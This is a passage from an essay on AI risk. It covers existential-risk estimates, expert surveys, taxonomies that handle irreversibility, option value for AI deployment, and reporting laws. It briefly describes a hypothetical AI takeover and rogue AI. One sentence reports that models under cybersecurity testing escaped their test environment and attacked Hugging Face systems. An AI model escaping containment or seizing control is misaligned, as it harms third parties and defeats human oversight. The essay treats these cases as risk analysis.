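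10% × 5% + 1% = 1.5%

| Change | C | I | N | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Halve the chance of catastrophe | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1.25% |
| Halve the chance that it proves permanent | 10% | 2.5% | 1% | 1.25% |
| Halve the chance of loss without a catastrophe | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

In this example, a catastrophe is ten times as likely as a quiet permanent loss, but the quiet loss accounts for two-thirds of the existential risk because societies recover from 19 out of 20 catastrophes. This result depends on I, the chance that a catastrophe proves permanent. If I were 20% instead of 5%, catastrophes would contribute 2 percentage points of existential risk and the quiet loss only 1. The two contributions are equal when I is 10%. Which risk is larger therefore depends heavily on whether the historical record of recovery applies to AI.

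The formula can mislead people who treat C, the chance of a catastrophe, as the chance of a single kind of event. Suppose the 10% consists of an 8% chance of a financial collapse, which societies always recover from, and a 2% chance of an engineered pandemic, which has a 25% chance of being permanent. The average for I, the chance that a catastrophe is permanent, is still 5%, because 2% × 25% = 0.5%, which is 5% of 10%. If a government then prevents every financial collapse, C falls from 10% to 2% and I rises from 5% to 25%. Either change alone gives a misleading picture of existential risk, which stays the same because C × I is still 0.5%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect and recommend comparing the product C × I rather than either factor alone.

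Permanent loss here includes extinction, the loss of the capacity for civilization, and the loss of human influence over the future. If each has a 5% chance of following a catastrophe, the chance of at least one (I) could be anywhere from 5%, if they always occur together, to 15%, if no two ever do. Multiplying the three chances of avoiding them would be a mistake, because the same event could cause more than one.

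### What forecasters expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who thought that 18 of 24 AI risks had at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm by 2030 if organizations and governments took no additional measures. Their highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. Assuming practical, cost-effective measures were taken, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

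A harm could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Societies routinely recover from losses of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The same category also includes "authoritarian lock-in", which might never end. The researchers acknowledge that these harms are not equivalent and suggest that lock-in might belong with events that kill more than 100 million people.

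The percentages are therefore very weak evidence about permanence. An expert who expected an expensive wave of fraud could have given the same answer as one who expected a permanent dictatorship. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People who specialize in a danger may also be unusually worried about it.

The 18 figures also cannot be combined into one. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the survey, the researchers caution against doing so because the categories overlap. A single AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon could count under several of them. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but this ignores the overlap.

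A more recent survey shows how much estimates depend on the threshold for harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. For the experts, that implies about a 16% chance by that year.

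The survey also included a much higher threshold, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years.

| Speed of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Over roughly the same five years, the experts' median estimate of the chance is about 16% for the lower threshold and 1% or less for the higher one. Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to act as warnings and lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

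In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. A few weeks earlier, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But the panel may be underestimating the pace. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluator METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours. The bottom row of the table therefore probably deserves more weight than the panel's dates imply.

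The 2026 survey did not report a forecast of extinction, but the older Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. It finished in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Catastrophe again meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

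Because the tournament separated the two, it gives a rough idea of how often the forecasters thought a catastrophe would end in extinction:

experts: 6% ÷ 20% = 30%

superforecasters: 1% ÷ 9% = 11%

For AI alone, the experts' median estimates were about 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, a ratio of one in four, though dividing one median by another gives only an approximation.

These ratios are hard to reconcile with Rodriguez's work. She thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely even if 99.99% of people died, and most events that kill a tenth of humanity would leave billions alive. The forecasters may have been careless about small probabilities, or they may have expected that the worst disasters, especially those involving AI, would not stop partway and leave survivors to rebuild. If so, past recoveries from plagues and wars are weak evidence against their view.

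We can estimate C × I for extinction alone by applying the tournament's ratios to the newer forecast. With rapid progress and a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, it is between about 1% (using the superforecasters' ratio) and 3% (using the experts'). With slow progress, it is between 0.2% and 0.6%.

Estimates of N are much harder to find. The closest may be from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) quotes one of its questions, which asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. The audience at the Harvard event, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a mean of 50.5%. The gap shows how much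 the answer depends on who is asked, though people who choose to attend a talk on existential risk are not a typical sample.

The researchers' 5% covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment. Subtracting the 1 to 3% for extinction doesn't give the risk of permanent disempowerment alone, because the groups, dates and wording behind the estimates differ too much.

A follow-up to the tournament came closer to measuring permanence. It brought together people worried about AI and people skeptical of the risk, and defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. After long discussion, the two groups' estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe were still about 20 percentage points apart. Even this definition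 leaves out futures in which AI systems or a small group of people hold power permanently while the economy booms.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey included one question about political power. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies now among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The survey did not cover how long those regimes would last.

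## Where irreversibility belongs in a taxonomy of AI risks

The expert survey that classed both an expensive wave of fraud and a permanent dictatorship as "catastrophic" measured how large a harm would be, but not how long it would last. A classification can record permanence either as a category for permanent harms or as an attribute on which every risk is rated. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* has a category, "irreversible change". Several other schemes treat permanence as an attribute, though some of them mention it and then leave it out of their ratings.

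### Tests for a taxonomy

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, in which every object has exactly one characteristic per dimension. A taxonomy of cars might have the dimensions "fuel" and "color". "Red" and "electric" can't be alternatives in the same dimension, because a car can be both. In effect, the definition requires each dimension to divide objects by a single principle.

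The definition also rules out overlaps and gaps within a dimension. If the only fuel categories are gasoline and electricity, a hybrid car fits both and a hydrogen car fits neither. Adding "hybrid" and "other" as categories fixes both problems, though a buyer learns very little about a car from the label "other".

A taxonomy can follow these rules and still be useless, so Nickerson and colleagues add five conditions for usefulness. A taxonomy should be concise enough to understand and detailed enough to tell the objects apart, though these aims can conflict. It should also cover the whole subject, have room for new kinds of object, and help explain the objects instead of just describing them. They call these conditions necessary but not sufficient, and they don't think anyone can define a single best taxonomy. They recommend starting with the purpose. For example, a taxonomy of computers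 for buyers who care about speed needs different dimensions from one for buyers who care about how they will use the machine.

Many published taxonomies don't follow any explicit method. Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and classed 24 as intuitive, meaning the researchers had chosen groups that made sense to them. Some papers presented plain lists as taxonomies. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 164 later articles and found that researchers rarely evaluated the taxonomies they built.

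It is fair to apply these tests to the 13 categories of systemic risk because Uuk and colleagues planned to use both papers to refine their list, which they described as a first version.

### What the 13 categories name

The categories do not all answer the same question about a risk.

| What the category names | Categories |
|---|---|
| A cause of harm | Control, warfare |
| Something that AI could harm | Democracy, economy, environment, fundamental rights, information, non-humans, security |
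| A kind of unfairness | Discrimination |
| A shift in who holds power | Power |
| A failed response | Governance |
| A property of the outcome | Irreversible change |

Some of these placements are debatable. A concentration of power, for example, results from some harms and causes others. But no rearrangement would reduce the table to one row. A list that mixes causes with effects will have overlapping categories, because every effect has a cause. "Control" refers to AI systems that act against human interests, and such a system could damage democracy, the economy and the environment at once. If regulators had failed to stop it, "governance" would apply too.

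Treating the list as 13 separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a risk involves a loss of control or whether it harms democracy, would give every risk exactly one answer to each question, as the definition requires, but the result would not be concise. Each question would be a dimension with two characteristics, so the 13 together would allow 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations of answers. Any arbitrary set of labels could also pass the test this way, so passing it would be little evidence that the list is a good taxonomy.

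### What "irreversible change" covers

The name of this category is broader than its definition. Uuk and colleagues limit it to deep, hard-to-reverse damage to a society's structures, norms and relationships, so a risk qualifies only if it is permanent and affects society and culture. The extinction of a species is permanent, but it belongs under "environment" or "harms to non-humans" because the damage is not to society. A brief moral panic is excluded because it does not last. Most permanent harms fall outside this category, although its name, taken literally, would cover all of them.

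Human extinction doesn't fit the definition well either. It would end every human relationship, but few people would describe it as a change in relationships. The list does cover several ways extinction could happen. If a rogue AI killed everyone, the risk would belong under "control", and if terrorists did it with a pathogen that AI had helped them design, it would belong under "warfare". But neither category distinguishes killing a thousand people from killing everyone.

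This makes the review's summary confusing. It gives control as an example of an "operational" concern and irreversible change as an example of an "existential" one. But "control" explicitly includes rogue AI, which has been the standard example of an existential risk from AI since Bostrom's story about paperclips. "Irreversible change" could include the disappearance of a wedding custom, which wouldn't damage humanity's prospects. The two labels are nearly reversed by Bostrom's or Ord's definition of existential risk. Uuk and colleagues may have meant "existential" in the looser sense of affecting what human life is like. Still, a policymaker who read only the summary could conclude that losing control of AI was an engineering problem and that the worst outcomes would come from other risks.

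### Sorting four cases

Four imaginary cases show how the list works in practice.

- **Hospital shutdown:** Criminals use AI to break into a country's hospital computers. The hospitals close for two weeks, and some patients die.
- **Job loss:** Companies replace a fifth of a country's workers with AI, and employment takes ten years to recover.
- **Regime:** A government uses AI to watch its citizens and stays in power for several generations.
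- **Takeover:** An AI system seizes power over the whole world. Many people survive, but they never regain control.

| Case | Clear matches among the 13 categories | Possible matches |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital shutdown | None | Security, fundamental rights |
| Job loss | Economy | Discrimination, irreversible change |
| Regime | Democracy, fundamental rights, power | Information, irreversible change |
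| Takeover | Control | Democracy, fundamental rights, irreversible change |

The hospital shutdown doesn't fit well into any category. "Security" covers cyber warfare and other national or international threats, which doesn't easily describe a gang seeking money, and no category covers health. The omission of health is surprising because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which Uuk and colleagues adopted, lists public health first among harms to society.

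"Irreversible change" might fit each of the other three cases. Ten years of mass unemployment would probably change family life and social norms in ways that were hard to reverse, even if the jobs came back, and so would the regime. Despite its name, then, the category doesn't separate permanent harms from temporary ones, because it could include both a recession from which the country recovers and a permanent AI takeover.

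Rating the cases by attributes gives a clearer picture.

| Case | Who or what causes it | What it mainly harms | How long it lasts | Does society recover? | Do all the victims recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital shutdown | Criminals | Health | Two weeks | Yes | No |
| Job loss | Employers | Livelihoods | Ten years | Yes | Probably not |
| Regime | A government | Political freedom | Generations | Unknown | No |
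| Takeover | An AI system | Human control | Forever | No | No |

Each column follows a single principle, so a case needs only one entry in each. The table can also show that society recovered from the hospital shutdown even though patients died. With a single category for irreversible harm, an analyst would have to either ignore the deaths or exaggerate the damage to society. If the regime unexpectedly fell after 15 years, the analyst would only have to change the entries for duration and recovery, not those for cause or harm to political freedom.

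Using the attributes still requires judgment. "Unknown" is an honest answer for the regime, but an estimate of the odds of recovery would be more informative.

### Permanence in the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice treats permanence as an attribute. An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes systemic risks in several separate ways:

- **Types:** risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
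- **Nature:** the three essential characteristics from the AI Act and six contributing ones. Besides being "difficult or impossible to reverse", a risk may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, develop quickly, set off other risks, or allow a few people to cause disproportionate harm.
- **Sources:** what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the circumstances in which people use it.

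This arrangement separates principles much better than the 13 categories do. A company can record that a cyberattack threatens public health, that it would develop quickly, and that its source is a model's hacking ability, without choosing among the three. The types of risk still overlap, as acknowledged in the appendix. "Society as a whole" is also broad enough to include the other four, which helps prevent gaps but increases the overlap.

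The larger problem is that, later in the process, permanence can't affect whether four of the risks are included. A company that follows the code lists the risks its model might pose, then decides which are systemic by examining their nature, including whether they would be hard to reverse. But it must include four risks whatever it finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

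After identifying the risks, the company estimates the probability and severity of each. The code does not list reversibility as a separate part of this estimate. One of its sample formats pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. In this format, a two-week hospital shutdown and the permanent destruction of a country's historical archives would get the same estimate if each had a 1 to 2% chance of happening and would cause between €5 billion and €10 billion in damage.

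A careful company could treat the permanence of a harm as part of its severity. The code also lets companies use "other suitable metrics" alongside a model's capabilities when they decide which risks are acceptable, and the chance of recovery could be one of them. But a company could also examine reversibility when identifying its risks and not mention it after that.

### Crossing cause with severity

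Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give permanence a more prominent place. They sort risks by three causes and then by three levels of severity, which gives nine combinations. The causes are misuse, in which people use AI to do harm; misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend; and systemic risks, which come from how AI interacts with society and can arise without anyone intending them. The levels of severity are individual or local, catastrophic but recoverable, and existential.

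The hospital shutdown is misuse with local severity, or perhaps catastrophic severity if it affects enough people. Grey and Segerie give mass unemployment as an example of a catastrophic systemic risk. They classify an AI takeover that permanently disempowers humanity as existential, with misalignment as its cause. The regime's severity level depends on how long it lasts. They give authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as an example of a catastrophic risk, but a stable totalitarian regime that no one can remove is existential. Severity levels have an advantage over the 13 categories here, because they separate a permanent event from a temporary one of the same kind.

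Even so, the severity scale combines how many people a harm affects with whether they can recover, which Bostrom's grid puts on separate axes. A single scale has no suitable level for permanent harm to a small group. If an AI company's translation service hastened the death of a language with 5,000 speakers, the loss would be local but could never be undone. Grey and Segerie's scale would put it at the lowest level, along with a traffic jam caused by faulty software.

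The boundaries between the levels are also loose. Grey and Segerie describe catastrophic risks as affecting about 10% of the world's population (roughly 800 million people), but they also say that such risks affect "millions to billions". They say local risks already harm thousands to hundreds of thousands of people, so it is unclear where a harm to 50 million people belongs.

Grey and Segerie acknowledge that the causes also overlap, and expect most real risks to combine several. For example, competition might push a company to release a misaligned model early, and a criminal might then misuse it. Grey and Segerie chose their categories to explain the subject to readers, not to give every risk a unique place. The scheme works well for that purpose, but it would work less well for an agency that wanted to count risks or divide a budget by cause.

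### Rating risks on many dimensions

Other schemes use more attributes. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* mentions reversibility as a dimension of harm, along with scope, scale and potential for recurrence. Recurrence is easy to confuse with permanence. A biased hiring tool may do reversible harm every week for years, whereas human extinction would be permanent but could happen only once.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* rates six risks on seven dimensions:

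- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether it comes from an AI system's abilities or its failures
- whether humans or AI systems cause it
- whether one AI agent or several are involved
- whether it follows a simple chain of events or a tangled one
- whether it spreads to people who had no part in the activity
- whether it is a direct or an indirect effect

Reversibility is not among the paper's seven dimensions, although the paper cites two earlier schemes that include it, one of them the EU's code. Its summary therefore gives almost the same ratings to cyberattacks as to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The ratings differ only on the cause of harm, which is human for the weapons but may vary for cyberattacks. Yet a country can usually restore its computers after a cyberattack, whereas an engineered pandemic could kill billions of people.

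The omission also affects the paper's historical comparisons. The paper illustrates a sudden loss of control with the 1973 coup in Chile, which led to 17 years of military dictatorship. It illustrates a gradual one with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from the American stock market and prices rebounded in less than half an hour. The paper is right that both events show people losing control of a system they thought they could manage. But Chileans eventually regained democracy and the market recovered, so neither event shows what would make a loss of control permanent, a limit that a column for reversibility would have made obvious.

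*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) sorts 66 harms into 11 categories and ranks the categories by reversibility. Environmental harm is ranked least reversible because extinct species don't return and ecosystems can take centuries to recover. Financial and occupational harm is ranked most reversible because people can often find new jobs or receive compensation. The taxonomy also rates how long each kind of harm tends to last, from the short term to generations.

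Ranking whole categories produces some strange results. Damage to physical infrastructure ranks second and physical or medical harm third, so a collapsed bridge belongs to a less reversible category than a death. Khan and Prithula note that minor injuries may heal while death is irreversible, and that a disaster that destroys infrastructure may also kill people, but a single rank for each category can't show this. The decade of job loss has the same problem. Occupational harm may be the most reversible category overall, but the loss is permanent for a worker who loses a job at 55 and never finds another.

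Khan and Prithula's categories also overlap, although they designed them to be mutually exclusive. A mass layoff could count as "workforce and employment harm" under economic harm to organizations and as "job loss and economic insecurity" under economic harm to individuals. The 66 harms they name do not include human extinction.

Khan and Prithula compare how 11 ethical theories treat irreversibility. They think it matters a great deal to utilitarians, because lasting harm adds up. It matters less to people who judge actions by duties or rights, who would call a violation wrong even if someone later repaired the damage. People who disagree about how much irreversibility matters can still agree to record it, then decide for themselves how much weight to give the rating.

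The two researchers also use the term "meta-harms" for the ways in which harms develop. For instance, a harm may take years to appear, be hard to see, or reinforce itself. These are attributes too, and they could help identify the accumulative pathway that Kasirzadeh describes. A slow, self-reinforcing harm that nobody notices is more likely to become permanent than one that is widely reported the next day.

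### The MIT repository's two taxonomies

The largest attempt to organize these lists is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. They found that people often used one word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, could refer to a model leaking personal data or to freedom from government surveillance. The frameworks were also incomplete, each covering on average only eight of the 24 subdomains the researchers identified.

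Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies instead of one. Their Causal Taxonomy has three dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk | Human, AI, other |
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, other |
| Timing | Before deployment, after deployment, other |

Each risk gets exactly one answer in each dimension, as Nickerson and colleagues require. The answer "Other" ensures that there are no gaps, but it combines very different kinds of risk. In the dimension for who or what causes the risk, "Other" contains about 21% of the risks and covers both harms that arise from the interaction of humans and AI and harms whose cause the original framework didn't specify.

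The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks into seven areas, such as misinformation and socioeconomic harm, and divides these into the 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues allow overlaps here. They present the domains as classifying risks by effect, but several refer to causes. "Malicious actors" describes who does the harm, and the domain for false information depends on whether someone spread it on purpose. "Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" appear among the socioeconomic and environmental harms, though they are mainly reasons why other harms occur. Having two taxonomies makes separating causes from effects look easier than it is.

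Neither taxonomy distinguishes permanent harms from temporary ones. The definitions on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* would classify the hospital shutdown, the regime and the job losses as human, intentional and after deployment. The job losses count as intentional because the term includes any outcome that people expect when they pursue a goal, and employers who replace their staff with AI expect to lay people off. Only the takeover has a different cause. The domains separate the four cases by subject, but a surveillance state that lasts five years belongs in the same subdomains as one that lasts five centuries.

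Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture likelihood, severity or the interactions between risks. They also haven't tested whether people outside the team would classify new risks the same way. But their approach would make it easy to add permanence as a fourth dimension, with the values "recoverable", "permanent" and "unknown", without changing the rest of the repository.

### The case for a separate category

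One reason to keep "irreversible change" is that none of the other 12 categories covers slow cultural change. Suppose that over 30 years people come to prefer AI companions to friends, and children grow up without learning how to settle a quarrel. This could happen while the economy thrives, elections stay fair, and no one's rights are violated. Only "irreversible change" mentions the norms and relationships that would have been affected.

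However, the gap is in subject matter, not permanence. A category called "culture and relationships" would fill it just as well and would also cover cultural harms that people can reverse. Other classifications already cover this subject. Khan and Prithula list "societal and cultural erosion" and the loss of family and community bonds among their 66 harms. Slattery and colleagues mention weaker social ties under overreliance on AI, and a more uniform culture under the devaluation of human effort.

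A better reason to keep the category is that it is harder to overlook than an attribute, which people easily forget to rate. *Dimensional Characterization* cites reversibility but leaves it out, and a company that follows the EU's code can stop considering reversibility before it estimates severity. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organizations use their 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a product. If "irreversible change" were on such a checklist, reviewers would have to enter a response for it.

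But a reviewer who fills in that line might then feel free to ignore permanence in the other 12 areas. The definition in the 2024 review would prompt the reviewer to consider whether a product could permanently change social norms, but not whether an arms race or a loss of control could be permanent.

Nickerson and colleagues' definition, which requires every object to have a characteristic in every dimension, suggests a way around this problem. A form could require an answer about reversibility for each risk, accepting "unknown" but not a blank. The question would then be as hard to overlook as a category, and it would apply to all the risks. People could still write "unknown" every time, but readers would be able to see this.

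### What each arrangement loses

The arrangements fail different tests, and none of them keeps all the information that someone concerned with permanence would want.

| Arrangement | One principle at a time? | Free of overlaps? | Free of gaps? | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues: 13 categories | No | No | No, health is missing | Whether harms in the other 12 categories are permanent |
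| European Commission: types, nature and sources | Mostly | No, the types overlap | Probably | Permanence, unless companies include it in severity |
| Grey and Segerie: cause and severity | No, severity mixes scale with permanence | No, the causes overlap | No, permanent local harm has no place | The difference between temporary and permanent local harm |
| *Dimensional Characterization*: seven dimensions | Yes | Mostly | Yes, with "variable" as an answer | Permanence |
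| Khan and Prithula: 11 ranked categories | Mostly | No | No, extinction is missing | Differences in permanence within a category |
| Slattery and colleagues: causes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with "other" as an answer | Permanence and severity |
| Slattery and colleagues: domains | No | No | Probably | Permanence and severity |

The repository's taxonomy of causes is the only arrangement that clearly passes all three formal tests, but it does not cover how bad a harm would be or how long it would last. It helps someone decide whether to regulate the people who use AI or the systems themselves. Grey and Segerie's scheme breaks more of the rules but is more useful to someone who wants to know which harms are permanent. This is why Nickerson and colleagues start with a taxonomy's purpose.

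To separate permanent harms from recoverable ones, it is better to treat irreversibility as an attribute of specific scenarios than as a category of risk. It makes little sense to ask whether "loss of control" is reversible, because the phrase covers both losing control for an afternoon and losing it forever. "Economy" and "warfare" are similarly broad. Companies already write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify under the EU's code, and they could rate the chance of recovery for each scenario without changing the categories.

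Adding reversibility to the MIT repository would require 1,725 more judgments. Many would be guesses, since the original frameworks often describe a risk in a single phrase. Slattery and colleagues didn't have enough information to assess the cause, intent or timing of 136 of the risks. They would probably have to mark many more as "unknown" for permanence, since a framework that names a harm often doesn't describe what would happen afterward.

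## Whether the distinction changes what should be done

Rating every scenario for permanence would take companies and regulators a lot of work, and it is worth doing only if the ratings would change their decisions. Bostrom argues that permanence should change them, but his argument depends on how much the distant future matters, which people dispute. Economists have a more modest reason to treat irreversible choices differently, and it holds even for someone who cares only about the next few years. If people make an irreversible choice when they expect to learn more soon, they lose the chance to act on what they learn.

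### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists call the value of being able to learn more before making an irreversible choice quasi-option value, and two papers introduced the idea in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to open a virgin redwood forest to logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, officials who waited could still clear the forest later, but they could not undo the decision once the trees were cut. Henry proved that planners who treat uncertain benefits as if they were sure to equal their average make irreversible choices too often, even if the planners are not averse to risk.

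Suppose a government could hand its power grid to an AI system this year. The system would bring a benefit of 10 in the first year and, in the second, either 20 if it is sound (probability 0.8) or −60 if it has a hidden flaw (probability 0.2). Engineers will find out which before the second year starts, whether or not the system is running by then.

irreversible deployment now: 10 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−60) = 14

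waiting a year: 0 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16

reversible deployment now: 10 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 26

Waiting is better than deploying the system now, because the government gives up the first year's benefit but avoids being left with a flawed system. An analyst who compared only deploying now with never deploying would approve the plan, since 14 is more than zero. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the best choice open to someone who must commit today, which here is 2.

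Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, use the term for a different quantity. A government that waited a year and learned about the flaw could expect 16 from the second year, whereas one that waited and learned nothing could expect only 4. Their quantity is the difference, 12, which they treat as a tax on the irreversible choice. Subtracting it from the value of immediate deployment leaves 2, which is less than 4, so the government should wait, as it should under the other definition.

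An irreversible action may still be the right one. If the first-year benefit were 13 instead of 10, deploying at once would be worth 17 and waiting would still be worth 16. Fisher and Hanemann quote the 1974 paper to make the same point.

The biggest gain in the example comes from making the deployment reversible. The government should be willing to pay up to 10 for this, perhaps by keeping manual controls and staff who know how to use them. Even if removing a flawed system cost 40, deploying now would be worth 18 (26 − 0.2 × 40), which is still better than waiting. Waiting is better only if removal costs more than 50, so an estimate of the removal cost would be useful.

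All of this assumes that engineers find the flaw before it does damage. An off switch can't prevent the damage if the first sign of the flaw is a ruined power grid.

The argument also doesn't determine the 0.2 or the −60, the numbers people mostly disagree about when they disagree about AI. The OECD found few attempts to measure quasi-option value. In one study of forests in Costa Rica, quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

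### When only deployment teaches

Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann discuss cases in which people can learn only by acting, as when an oil company has to drill to find out how much oil there is. If nobody could discover the grid system's flaw without running the system, waiting would be worth 4 and deploying now would be worth 14.

A small trial might be better than either. If the government put a tenth of the grid under the system and that was enough to reveal any flaw, the trial would be worth

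0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−6) = 15.8

This supports releasing AI models in stages, provided that a small release can do only a small amount of harm. A biased hiring tool meets that condition because it can reject only the people who apply through it, but a system that can copy itself or attack other computers may not. If one small trial could do the full damage of 60, the trial would be worth only 5, because the government would be taking the whole risk for a tenth of the first year's benefit.

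Fisher and Hanemann thought that scientists could reduce most environmental uncertainty through research, without cutting anything down. AI developers also test models before releasing them, but the tests are not always contained. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills when they broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Of the about 1,200 AI agents involved, 700 took part in the attack.

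Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that general-purpose models are a poor fit for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. A model has so many uses that nobody can credibly estimate how much would be lost by wrongly approving or rejecting it.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has used option theory to defend extra precautions against irreversible harm, but he also warns that caution can itself cause irreversible harm. In one sense, every loss is irreversible. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that if a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody will ever have that oil in those five years. The power grid example includes a loss of this kind, since a government that waits never gets the first year's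 10.

Other losses from delay are easy to leave out. Suppose the AI system would also have prevented blackouts in the first year, and some hospital patients die in them. If their deaths count as a further loss of 3, waiting is worth 13 and the government should deploy at once. Sunstein's own example is climate policy. Cutting fossil fuel use may increase the use of nuclear power, which also has irreversible dangers, and companies can't recover what they spend on cleaner equipment. Sunstein adds in an earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), that removing the worst case sometimes causes more serious problems than it solves.

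When there are irreversible losses on both sides, the choice still depends on how large and how likely they are. Sunstein concluded that the irreversible losses from climate change were probably large enough to justify the irreversible costs of preventing it. Permanently losing control over AI would be a much larger loss than going a year without a better power grid, but someone who thinks loss of control extremely unlikely could still reasonably give more weight to the patients.

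Sunstein also describes a sense of irreversibility that doesn't depend on losing options: something unique is gone, and no amount of money is equivalent to it. People mourn the loss of a tiger species in this sense. A government can use this idea to think about the loss, but not to decide how much to spend on preventing it. The death of a small language is irreversible in this sense, even if it closes off few choices for everyone else. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses.

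### Waiting to regulate

Charlie Bullock and Christoph Winter, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose "radical optionality", a strategy for governing AI based on keeping options open. According to Bullock (2026), governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate very advanced systems well if they arrive. Governments should protect whistleblowers, require companies to report what they know, and hire people who understand the technology. Bullock thinks these steps would improve security without significantly harming innovation.

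However, a government that postpones regulation differs from the government with the power grid, because companies go on releasing models while it waits and may take an irreversible step themselves. The OECD notes a similar difficulty with climate policy, where the damage from warming grows while governments wait for better science. Radical optionality therefore works best if dangerous systems arrive slowly or with clear warning. If they arrive quickly, officials could have all the information and staff they need and still act too late.

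Bullock accepts that people confident in the benefits of strict regulation will think his strategy doesn't go far enough, but he expects them to prefer it to the status quo. He and they could both be right. Reporting rules are useful both to people who want strict limits on AI now and to people who hope never to need them.

### Where the law draws its lines

Two laws already include reporting rules of this kind. Both define which dangers are serious enough to report, and neither definition depends on whether humanity would recover.

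California's SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers must publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage.

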